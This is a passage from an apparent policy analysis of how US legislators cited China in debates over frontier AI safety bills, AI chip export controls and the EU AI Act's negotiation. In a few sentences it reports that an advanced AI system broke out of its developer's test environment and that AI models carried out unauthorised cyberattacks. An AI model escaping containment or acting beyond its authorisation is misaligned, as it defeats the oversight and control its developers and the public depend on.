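| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | A public report on each new model, and reports of critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | A published safety framework and a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside verifier |

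A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks, whereas SB 53 lets companies set their own. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Unlike SB 53, the bill would require companies to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. This power is broader than the one in Romney's bill because it covers unreleased models, but it would cause far less routine delay. A developer could publish its report on the day of release and would have to stop only if the government found an imminent catastrophic risk.

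None of the duties described in the summary depends on what China does, but competition with China could still affect how verifiers apply the bill. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the summary does not specify which benefits count. A developer could argue that staying ahead of China is a benefit that justifies a riskier model. If verifiers agreed, the argument usually used to block safety rules would weaken this one after it became law.

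The sponsors also narrowed preemption. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, audits or incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as targets. Other state laws on AI, including those protecting children, would remain in force. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill, according to a statement archived by Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, had also been concerned about the draft. In another statement on Capitol Releases, Purser praised the new bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions but still wanted some improvements.

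The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections when they revised the bill. Employees could report a danger to the under secretary, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

### How one sponsor used China both ways

By July, Houchin had gone from citing China against state rules to citing adversaries in support of federal ones. "Innovation and guardrails are not opposites," she said in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), adding that both were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". She also noted that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week.

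Both arguments supported the same compromise, which would replace state laws on frontier safety with a single federal standard. Houchin sponsored the proposal both times, so her statements show that she adapted her argument, but not that either version changed her position. The escape gave her a reason she did not have in June to emphasise transparency.

In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed as sponsors only the six members who had released the June draft, three from each party, and the bill was waiting in committee. By then the House had seen the proposal with a warning about China, with a warning about adversaries, and after a serious incident. Members may have supported the bill without sponsoring it, but the sponsor list shows no effect from either warning or the incident.

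### September 2026

By September, researchers in the AI industry had resigned over safety, and several of the field's leaders were calling for stronger oversight. On September 15, Speaker Johnson opposed a moratorium because of China, but Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued the same day that the country could strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China, according to PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026).

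Warner and Johnson both accepted that there was a race but disagreed about how much safety measures would hold the country back. They were also partly talking about different policies. Warner's claim is easy to believe for audits and incident reports, which need not delay a release, but it would be much harder to defend for the moratorium Johnson was attacking.

Not all Republican senators agreed with Johnson or President Trump. Thom Tillis of North Carolina rejected Trump's description of the danger as a "hoax". He wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself, in "a kind of Manhattan Project", after which Congress could put some of the results into law. Hawley said that the administration was already testing some models informally and that he would like "a little more process around it". But several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch that day had not covered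 AI regulation in any depth.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working on a bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. He called it the "right approach" but was unsure it would gain traction. Their aides said it built on a bill about AI innovation and accountability that the two had got through committee in the previous Congress. That earlier bill had gone further than Romney's, Hawley's or Obernolte's. Thune did not mention China in the remarks Roll Call quotes. His position as majority leader is a simpler explanation for any progress the new bill makes.

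At the June 2025 House hearing, Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall about a red line for China and accepted a government role in testing. By September 2026, he and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had a bill that would require powerful frontier models to have a "kill switch" and would give the Department of Homeland Security new power to order shutdowns.

Moran comes closer than anyone else in Congress to having started from rivalry with China and arrived at a safety requirement. Beall may have influenced him by separating the race against China from the race to keep control of AI. But Moran was already interested enough to ask the question, and more than a year of AI news followed the exchange. He may also have come to the bill through Lieu. The exchange with Beall shows only that concern about China did not prevent Moran from supporting a strict rule.

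Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went furthest. The bill they introduced that month would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, according to the magazine *Reason*. Johnson's objection applies most strongly to a national pause, because Chinese developers could keep working. Sanders had already offered one answer, international cooperation, which he called for in an appearance with two Chinese scientists.

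None of this led to a vote on frontier safety before the midterm elections. On 28 September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress might plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

### China as a partner in safety

On 23 September, the day before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Maria Cantwell and 16 other senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on frontier AI. In their letter, included in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, they called for common standards on development and testing, human control of autonomous systems, and technical ways to check each side's compliance. The senators cited recent safety incidents as evidence that unregulated testing and release threatened national and international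 infrastructure.

The letter addressed a weakness in the case for purely national rules, which is that legislators may fear China will overtake a regulated American industry. They have less to fear if Chinese developers accept comparable limits, but those who distrust Beijing would need a way to verify compliance. The senators also wrote that protecting American "safety and leadership" would require cooperation, so they still wanted the United States to lead.

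Cantwell, who had warned of another Huawei in May 2025, now treated China as a government with which to write standards. She wanted strong federal standards both times, and on 15 September she had also asked the Senate for independent testing. As with Houchin, China's role in her argument changed much more than her position did.

The letter was a request for the president to negotiate and placed no duty on any company. It had almost three times as many signatures as the FRONTIER Act had sponsors, but signing a letter is much easier than sponsoring a bill, and the two came from different chambers. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of how many senators would vote for mandatory audits.

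Johnson expected Trump and Xi to make commitments to each other in the talks, and for him diplomacy could substitute for legislation. Cantwell and her colleagues wanted a detailed agreement, and several of them also wanted domestic laws.

After the September summit, the US government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. Supporters of safety rules can now point out that a president who called the danger a hoax has discussed guardrails with Xi. Opponents can reply that Congress should wait to see what China accepts. Neither side can yet cite the talks as evidence that China would match an American audit requirement.

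### Did citing the rival win support?

The three bills that have a full text or official summary allow a rough comparison:

| Bill | How the sponsors used the rival | Sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney and colleagues, December 2024 | In the title and stated aims | 5 senators | Sent to committee, then expired |
| Hawley and Blumenthal, September 2025 | As one possible misuser of AI | 2 senators | Sent to committee |
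| Obernolte and Trahan, July 2026 | By one sponsor, to support guardrails | 6 House members | Sent to committee |

Romney's bill, which emphasised foreign adversaries the most, had more than twice as many Senate sponsors as Hawley's, which emphasised them the least. But the difference is only three senators, and the bills differed in many other ways. Romney and his colleagues had spent months consulting the technology industry and government. Hawley's bill raised the possibility of nationalising AI development, which would put off many Republicans however its sponsors described it.

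By September, none of these bills had received a hearing or a vote, which are harder to secure than co-sponsors. Citing the foreign rival did not overcome the opposition of committee chairs and party leaders, although Romney's bill had too little time to be a fair test of this.

The clearest change in support came from Public Knowledge and AVERI, which endorsed the proposal after its sponsors rewrote the preemption and audit provisions. Neither group gave a reason involving China. This was not a framing effect, because the proposal itself had changed. The endorsements suggest that sponsors could win more allies by changing the text than by changing how they described it.

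Citing adversaries may still have helped in ways that don't show up in the number of sponsors. Republicans who dislike regulation could join a safety bill presented as a way to preserve American leadership without appearing to side with its critics on the left. Five of the six FRONTIER Act sponsors used similar language in June or July, mentioning leadership, competitiveness or innovation. A bipartisan bill may require such language, which would explain why sponsors keep using it even though there is little sign that it wins new supporters.

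### Incidents, companies and the midterms

The debate began before the escape in July. The six sponsors had published their draft in June, and Romney's and Hawley's bills were older still. But after July, legislators could cite an actual incident instead of a forecast, which helps explain the debate's urgency. Houchin did so within days, and the 17 senators in September. Public Knowledge wanted Congress to act "before the next major incident". On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) linked unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models to fears that AI might escape human control altogether.

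The companies' warnings made it harder to argue that regulation would cripple American developers, since some of those developers were asking for it. OpenAI had asked California for stronger rules in August, a year after warning that state regulation would help China. Johnson could still keep his position by replying that companies were free to slow down on their own.

Some critics on the left distrusted the warnings too. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI might want a slowdown because they were spending investors' money so fast. If so, legislators could learn little about the danger from the companies' change of position. The change would still weaken the China argument, because a company that wants a slowdown for financial reasons has no incentive to claim that slowing down would give China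 the lead.

The midterm elections may matter most, because they can change which bills advance without changing any legislator's mind. Wilkins (2026) reported in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation* that Democrats won control of Congress in November and began preparing AI legislation within days. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats debating how to set guardrails quickly. From January, new chairs will decide which bills get hearings. If Cantwell replaces Cruz at the Commerce Committee, a bill like Hawley's could advance simply because the chair supports independent testing. An observer might then wrongly conclude that senators had stopped worrying about China.

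The elections also sharpened a disagreement among Democrats. Lieu helped lead the commission that rejected the June draft, and he promised the commission's own framework by the end of 2026. But Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what Democrats were doing on AI. The party now has less reason to accept preemption in exchange for Republican votes in the House.

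A federal safety requirement will still need Republican votes to overcome a veto, which takes two thirds of each chamber. In September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Unless he changes his mind, many more Republicans will have to join Hawley, Houchin and Moran, and some of the others will have heard for years that such rules help China.

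## Export controls on AI chips

On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chair, the South Carolina Republican Tim Scott, cited China and asked whether companies could be trusted with America's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". He told Huang that "profit will never come before patriotism", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). In September Speaker Johnson had also cited China, but to argue against a moratorium on AI development, and had said that AI companies could regulate themselves.

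Members of Congress cite China as a reason to restrict American companies more often on chips than on any other part of AI policy. Even so, Congress had not passed any of the main bills on chip sales by the time Huang testified.

### What the government already restricts

The Biden administration introduced the first broad controls in October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. A year later, it tightened the controls to cover slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the original limits.

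President Trump has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 his administration halted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, another chip designed to comply with the limits, but it allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Since 15 January 2026 officials have judged applications to sell China the H200, or a similar chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The conditions include a 25 per cent tariff, a 50 per cent cap on volume, outside testing and checks on the customer (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned.

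A ban on shipping chips does not stop a Chinese company from renting them over the internet. Scott mentioned reports that Chinese developers were doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The executive branch made all of these rules and can loosen them as quickly as it tightened them. Most of the bills in Congress would limit that freedom.

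### Two plans for beating China

Supporters of controls argue that selling advanced chips to China strengthens a military and commercial rival. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it "nonsensical" to give China "any advantage in this whatsoever", Roll Call reported. Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, said there was an "overwhelming consensus" that America must lead in AI. He accused the administration of giving away the country's advantages and using export controls as a "bargaining chip in tariff negotiations with China".

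Nvidia and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, cite the same rivalry to argue against export controls. They argue that if American companies cannot sell to China, Chinese buyers will turn to Huawei, which will use the revenue to improve its chips and then sell them to the rest of the world. Developers everywhere would then learn to build on Chinese hardware and software. The White House's AI Action Plan, which Sacks helped to write, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards". In written testimony, Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that America "must win" and argued that the world's AI infrastructure should use American technology (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

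Both sides can cite recent figures. Mills reports that the research firm Bernstein forecasts Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from roughly 40 per cent in 2025 to about 8 per cent by the end of 2026, while Huawei's will reach about 50 per cent. This looks like what Nvidia warned about. But Beijing has been steering Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, and Nvidia's share was falling in the same year that Washington agreed to consider H200 sales. If Beijing intends to replace American chips anyway, selling more of them would delay Huawei's growth only for as long as Beijing allowed.

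Market share is also the wrong measure of how much computing power China has. Suppose that Chinese companies would buy 100 units of computing power without controls, 40 of them from Nvidia. If controls remove those 40 and Chinese suppliers can make only 20 more, Nvidia's share falls to zero and Huawei's sales rise, but China has 80 units instead of 100. The controls would have worked, at least for a time, even though Nvidia lost the market. The argument for selling is strongest in the longer term, when the extra demand for Chinese chips might help their makers catch up.

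A legislator therefore has to judge how soon computing power will matter most. Even if two legislators both sincerely want to beat China, one who expects the decisive period to come within two or three years has good reason to deny China chips now, while one who expects decades of competition should worry more about Huawei.

The concern about standards is more persuasive for other countries than for China, where the government can tell companies what to buy. Mast's bill would speed up exports to allies while restricting sales to adversaries (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*, 2025). He thus accepted part of the case for spreading American technology, but not that it should be sold to China.

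Nvidia has a financial interest in its argument, as Mills points out. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but it helps explain why a chipmaker believes selling chips is patriotic while Anthropic, which buys computing power and competes with Chinese developers, supports controls.

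### The Senate hearing of 11 June 2026

Senators invoked China in two different ways at a Banking Committee hearing called "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance". Quaggin (2026) reported in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more to America's future than beating China in AI. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, said Congress could not remain "a bystander" while "millions more American chips are sent to China".

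Warren asked David Feith, a former National Security Council official, how worried policymakers should be about China getting advanced chips. "I think, very worried," he replied. He thought the chips would strengthen China's armed forces and help its companies compete with American ones. When asked, he also said Congress should pass three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, and he praised the bipartisanship behind them.

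Several Republican senators also argued at the hearing that restricting American companies too aggressively could help their Chinese competitors, according to IANS's *AI race with China takes centre stage in US Senate hearing* (2026). Senators agreed that China should not get ahead, but they disagreed about whether restrictions could prevent that or cause it.

Scott most clearly shows the difference between accepting the frame and supporting a bill. In June he said that the United States could not afford to let China "gain a technological edge". But he first signalled support for the chip bills almost six months later, on 3 December, according to Politico's report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

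### The bills and their progress

The annual defence bill has been the main route for chip controls. By early December 2026 the main proposals had reached these stages:

| Bill | What it would do | Main vote or support | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers priority over buyers in China | Senate passed it inside the 2025 defence bill, 77 to 20 | Negotiators removed it in December 2025 |
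| RESTRICT Act (Meeks) | Ban sales of the most advanced chips, including the H200 | 15 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans | In committee |
| AI Overwatch Act (Mast) | Ban Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months and let Congress block other licences | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 42 to 2 | In the agreed defence package |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to detect diverted chips | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 | In the agreed defence package |
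| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to renting chips remotely | House passed it, 369 to 22 | Defence package has similar language |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment | Backed by Warren and other senators in both parties | In the agreed defence package |

The GAIN AI Act, led by Banks, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. The Senate passed it in October 2025 as part of the defence bill, so the 77 senators who voted for the bill did not necessarily support this provision. Faisal reports that Nvidia lobbied against the provision with the White House's backing, and that negotiators removed it that December.

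In the same month, House Republicans failed to put the ban on state AI laws into the defence bill. Both proposals were responses to China, but the first would have restricted an American company, while the ban would have freed American companies from state rules. Both failed despite influential support.

A year later Huang told the Banking Committee that America should always get the most advanced chips first, a position that sounds much like the GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill, and asked, "Now you're saying you're for it?"

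### Two House bills, one day apart

Meeks introduced the RESTRICT Act on 18 December 2025, soon after Trump approved H200 sales. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 6879* (2025) lists 13 original co-sponsors, including Raja Krishnamoorthi and Sydney Kamlager-Dove. Two more Democrats and no Republicans joined later, according to AIP's *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies (RESTRICT) Act*.

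Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act the next day. Bloomberg's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported that his version would have required the government to tell Congress about plans to sell adversaries any chip at least as capable as the H20, and given legislators 30 days to respond. He modelled it on the way Congress oversees arms sales.

Mast's bill would have given Congress more power. Three days after he introduced it, Meeks and Warren were still invoking a 2018 law just to demand the Commerce Department's records on the H200 decision, according to Rep. Gregory Meeks's office (2025).

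Mast's committee took up his bill on 21 January. "This is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions," he said. "It is about the future of military warfare." Roll Call (2026) reported that he had rewritten the bill partly with "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. Committee Democrats supported the new version after an amendment banned some sales outright for two years, according to *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove, 2026). Meeks praised a new "restricted" tier of chips, which he said would stop sales of the Blackwell generation.

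Meeks's bill did not get a committee session of its own. Both bills cited the same rival and responded to the same decision by Trump, but only Mast's had a chairman behind it. That probably mattered more to their progress than how either sponsor talked about China. Mast's bill was also easier for Republicans to accept because it did not simply forbid what their president had just approved.

Negotiators later shortened the two-year ban to a minimum of 18 months. The US government could still license H200 sales case by case, but Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. Meeks and his co-sponsors had wanted to ban those sales.

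In December 2025 Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, filed a longer-lasting proposal, the SAFE CHIPS Act, which would have frozen the existing limits on chip sales to China and other adversaries for 30 months. *Andy Kim Co-Sponsors Bill Blocking Loosening of Chip Sales to China* lists the other backers as Republicans Tom Cotton and Dave McCormick and Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim. McCormick later supported the defence bill's language on remote access.

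### How the government would find a smuggled chip

The Chip Security Act would impose requirements that continue after a product is exported. Within a year of its passage, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The text that Mast's committee approved, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), lets the department choose software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site.

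One possible method is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a signal from a server in a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. A slow response proves much less, because an ordinary network delay could have caused it.

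Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move the evidence before inspectors arrived. This is a good objection, although the department could require surprise visits or choose location checks instead. The text also qualifies the duty with "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman suspects that the chip industry lobbied for longer deadlines than those in the original May 2025 version, but offers no proof.

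On 30 November Nvidia said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for American government audits. This makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that tracking is impossible, though the company can withdraw its own policy more easily than legislators can repeal a law.

### Why bills with wide support stalled

The simplest reason is that President Trump did not share Congress's view of chip sales. Three of the bills were moving through Congress while his administration was loosening restrictions (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Republicans who wanted to confront China also had to decide whether to oppose Trump, though many could avoid the choice while the bills remained in committee.

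The costs also fell heavily on a few companies, which gave them a strong reason to lobby. Nvidia and AMD pressed the White House and the Commerce Department in September 2026 to have the controls removed from the defence bill or softened, according to a Politico report that Mills relays. The benefits were spread across the whole country and were hard to measure or for voters to see.

Invoking China did little to overcome this opposition, because the companies could invoke it too. A Republican senator could support or oppose controls and still claim to be tough on Beijing. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued against controls on the grounds that they could harm the chip industry. Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong supported controls in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), arguing that Washington could not claim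 to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China.

The legislative procedure gave a few people great power over the result. The leaders of both chambers had agreed to include the three bills in the defence package, but they still needed approval from Scott, whose committee oversees export controls. He gave it shortly before the hearing with Huang on 3 December.

By then, Nvidia's Jensen Huang had admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. American intelligence officials reportedly suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. He testified that he did not believe she was a Chinese agent and that he had never given her confidential information. But he conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

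The scandal explains the timing of Scott's endorsement better than concern about China alone, which he had already expressed in June. It gave legislators a named company and an admission of smuggling, and made siding with Nvidia embarrassing. But it can't explain the whole effort. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, and by July senators were planning to put the three main bills into the defence package, months before the scandal became public.

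Trump still defended Huang on the day of the hearing. He wanted a "strong, tough, and concise" investigation, but said Huang should be free to continue his work if it found nothing important, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). On 4 December the defence package had not yet received a final vote. Attaching the controls to it would make them hard for Trump to veto, which is one reason their supporters chose it.

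The chip bills had nearly all the advantages that supporters of safety rules might hope to gain by talking about China. Both parties cited the threat, the chairman of a House committee wrote one of the bills, and another passed the House with 369 votes. Yet more than a year after the Senate first passed the GAIN AI Act, none of the bills had become law. A shared rival helped legislators agree on a subject and write bills together, but it did not settle whose theory was right or overcome opposition from a president and a powerful company.

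### Are chip controls safety requirements?

Most chip controls apply to chipmakers, equipment makers and data centres, and limit who can obtain computing power. They are not safety requirements, because they place no duties on AI developers. An American developer could comply with them all and still release a model that helps terrorists make a biological weapon. Citing China to justify these controls is still a supporting use of the rival, because the controls are security requirements.

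The controls may reduce some dangers indirectly. If China cannot build the most capable models, its armed forces cannot misuse them and its developers cannot lose control of them. A longer American lead could also give American developers time for safety work, as Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024. But the controls do not require this, and developers could use the whole lead to build stronger models sooner.

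Export controls on AI chips resemble safety regulation more in their tools than in their purpose. Licences, outside tests, audits and continuous monitoring are among the measures that opponents of safety regulation call too burdensome for frontier developers. Under the January 2026 rule, a company has to pay for outside testing before it exports an H200 chip, but no federal law requires outside testing of a frontier model before its release. Many legislators evidently object less to these tools than to using them on American companies to prevent harm that might occur in the United States.

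Knowing where large numbers of chips are might also help two governments check that neither is secretly training a dangerous model. But the controls could make such checks harder if they push Chinese developers towards Huawei, because more of the world's computing power would then come from chips that Washington cannot track.

On 3 December, Warren separated chip exports from domestic AI regulation. She said that the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. But she added that "no matter your view of AI regulation generally", no American she had met wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States. This was a sensible way to keep together a coalition that disagreed about domestic regulation, but it also meant that people's support for her position on chips did not show whether they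 supported testing.

### Who supports both

Congress had not voted on any of the federal testing bills by September 2026, so sponsorship is the best available evidence of whether the same legislators support both export controls and testing requirements.

| Legislator | Chip controls | Duties on developers |
|---|---|---|
| Romney, Reed, Moran, King and Hassan | Would have made chip sellers check foreign customers | Sponsored compulsory tests before release, in the same bill |
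| Hawley | Introduced a bill in January 2025 to end AI trade with China | Co-wrote the compulsory testing bill |
| Krishnamoorthi | Co-sponsored Meeks's ban and wrote an earlier bill | Was drafting the AGI Safety Act in June 2025 |
| Coons | Co-wrote the SAFE CHIPS Act | Criticised delay in regulating AI in 2023, but sponsored neither Senate testing bill |
| Warren | Backs all three bills in the defence package | Wants AI development reined in, but sponsored neither Senate testing bill |
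| Banks, Cotton, Ricketts and McCormick | Sponsored or championed chip bills | Sponsored neither Senate testing bill |

Krishnamoorthi's earlier bill, from August 2025, would have required both the president and Congress to approve any sale of advanced chips to China. Jill Tokuda, who had defended federal AI standards at the June 2025 House hearing, co-sponsored the bill, according to South Asian Herald's *Reps. Krishnamoorthi and Bera Introduce Bill to Block Advanced AI Chip Exports*.

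Most of the senators who proposed testing AI models also wanted to restrict chips, but the leading advocates of chip controls rarely sponsored or cosponsored a testing bill. This fits the idea that legislators find it easier to regulate an American company when the danger is that it might help someone foreign.

The sponsor lists are too short to prove that chip controls and AI testing attract different senators. None of the SAFE CHIPS Act's six original backers was among the six sponsors of the two Senate testing bills who were still in office when the Act was introduced. But two groups of six drawn at random from the 100 senators would have no member in common about two times in three. Senators also decline to sponsor bills they would vote for, and a Republican might dislike the details of Hawley's bill without opposing all testing.

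A recorded vote on compulsory testing would be much better evidence. If Banks, Cotton and Ricketts voted for it, the chip debate would look like a step towards regulating developers. If they voted against it because of China, they would be citing China both to restrict Nvidia and to spare the companies that buy its chips from testing.

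## The European Union's AI Act and its postponements

On 11 December 2023, two days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, French President Emmanuel Macron criticised it at an event in Toulouse. "We are very far from the Chinese and the Americans," he said, and warned that Europe could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal, 2023). American politicians fear losing a lead to China, whereas Macron thought Europe was already behind two rivals, one of which, the United States, is an ally.

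European politicians often call their goal "technological sovereignty", meaning that Europe should control the technology it depends on. People can use this idea to argue for rules or against them. In 2023, 150 European companies signed an open letter claiming that the AI Act would "jeopardise Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty". But a speaker in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, defended the Act as a legitimate way for Europe to set limits on AI, and then said that the United States and China should not have the worldwide competition to themselves. Both the companies and the speaker wanted Europe to have its own AI developers, but the speaker also wanted Europe to decide what any developer may do there.

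Like Mitt Romney's Senate bill, the Act covers foreign developers. Cooley explains that it applies to any company that puts AI on the EU market. OpenAI and DeepSeek therefore have the same duties there as a French start-up, though they can still release a model elsewhere first or keep it out of Europe.

### The 2023 negotiations

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, which represents the national governments, then had to agree on a text. The proposal mainly regulated uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. After the release of ChatGPT, Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for the developers of general-purpose models, then usually called foundation models.

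Two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, led the opposition to these duties. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, documented their access to politicians. Mistral, which had 22 employees, met a senior Commission official just over two months after its founding. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In its lobbying papers, the company asked the government to regulate applications of AI but not the models themselves, and German ministers adopted that position. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that this was necessary "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide", according to DailyAI.

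The companies also made an argument that did not invoke a foreign rival. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, compared a foundation model to the programming language C in a statement quoted by Willison (2023). Governments ban malware written in C but not the language itself. The comparison is weaker for a frontier model, because someone who misuses C has to supply the expertise, while a model may supply some of it.

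Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, argued for sovereignty and helped to organise the companies' letter. In 2022, he had said that Europe needed more regulation and that he would accept having different rules from the United States as a result. By 2023 he was Mistral's main lobbyist, and his shares in the company had reportedly earned him 23 million euros. His new job is the simpler explanation for his change of mind, though ChatGPT might have altered his view of the technology.

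In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments set out their common position in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper", or informal document for negotiators. They wrote that the law should let European companies "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI", but named no rival country. The governments wanted developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing each model's abilities, limits and test results. Companies that broke the codes would face no penalties at first.

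The three governments also opposed a two-tier system with stricter rules for some models, which is odd if their main concern was catching up with the Americans, because the stricter tier would mostly have covered American companies. According to The Decoder, an earlier plan would have made the code binding only on the largest providers, mainly American ones, and the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. They were worried about competition, but they responded by favoring light rules for everyone, including Europe's rivals.

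Parliament wanted binding rules on foundation models in the law itself, Agence Europe reported. Its officials walked out of talks over the change of approach, according to Brussels Signal (2023). On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a historic failure.

The negotiators reached a deal in December after a 36-hour session. It gave each side part of what it wanted:

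| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of rule | Binding law | Codes of conduct with compulsory model cards | Binding law |
| Tiers | Duties for all foundation models | One light set of rules | Basic duties, plus safety duties for the most powerful models |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

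Under the final Act, most developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses a "systemic risk". Safety rules require its developer to test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 1047. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that GPT-4 was the only model above the EU threshold at the time.

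Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups changed the outcome. It has good evidence that they had unusual access and that governments repeated their arguments. Parliament also failed to secure many of the duties it wanted, including checks on fundamental rights. But France, Germany and Italy got neither of their main demands, since the Act has binding rules and two tiers. The argument about a global race probably helped to weaken the rules for most models, but the strictest duties remained for the most advanced ones.

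Mensch later called the Act "perfectly manageable" for Mistral. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft invested €15 million and would train and distribute Mistral's models on its servers. The partnership made it harder to believe that exempting Mistral from rules would free Europe from dependence on American companies.

### From the Draghi report to the Paris summit

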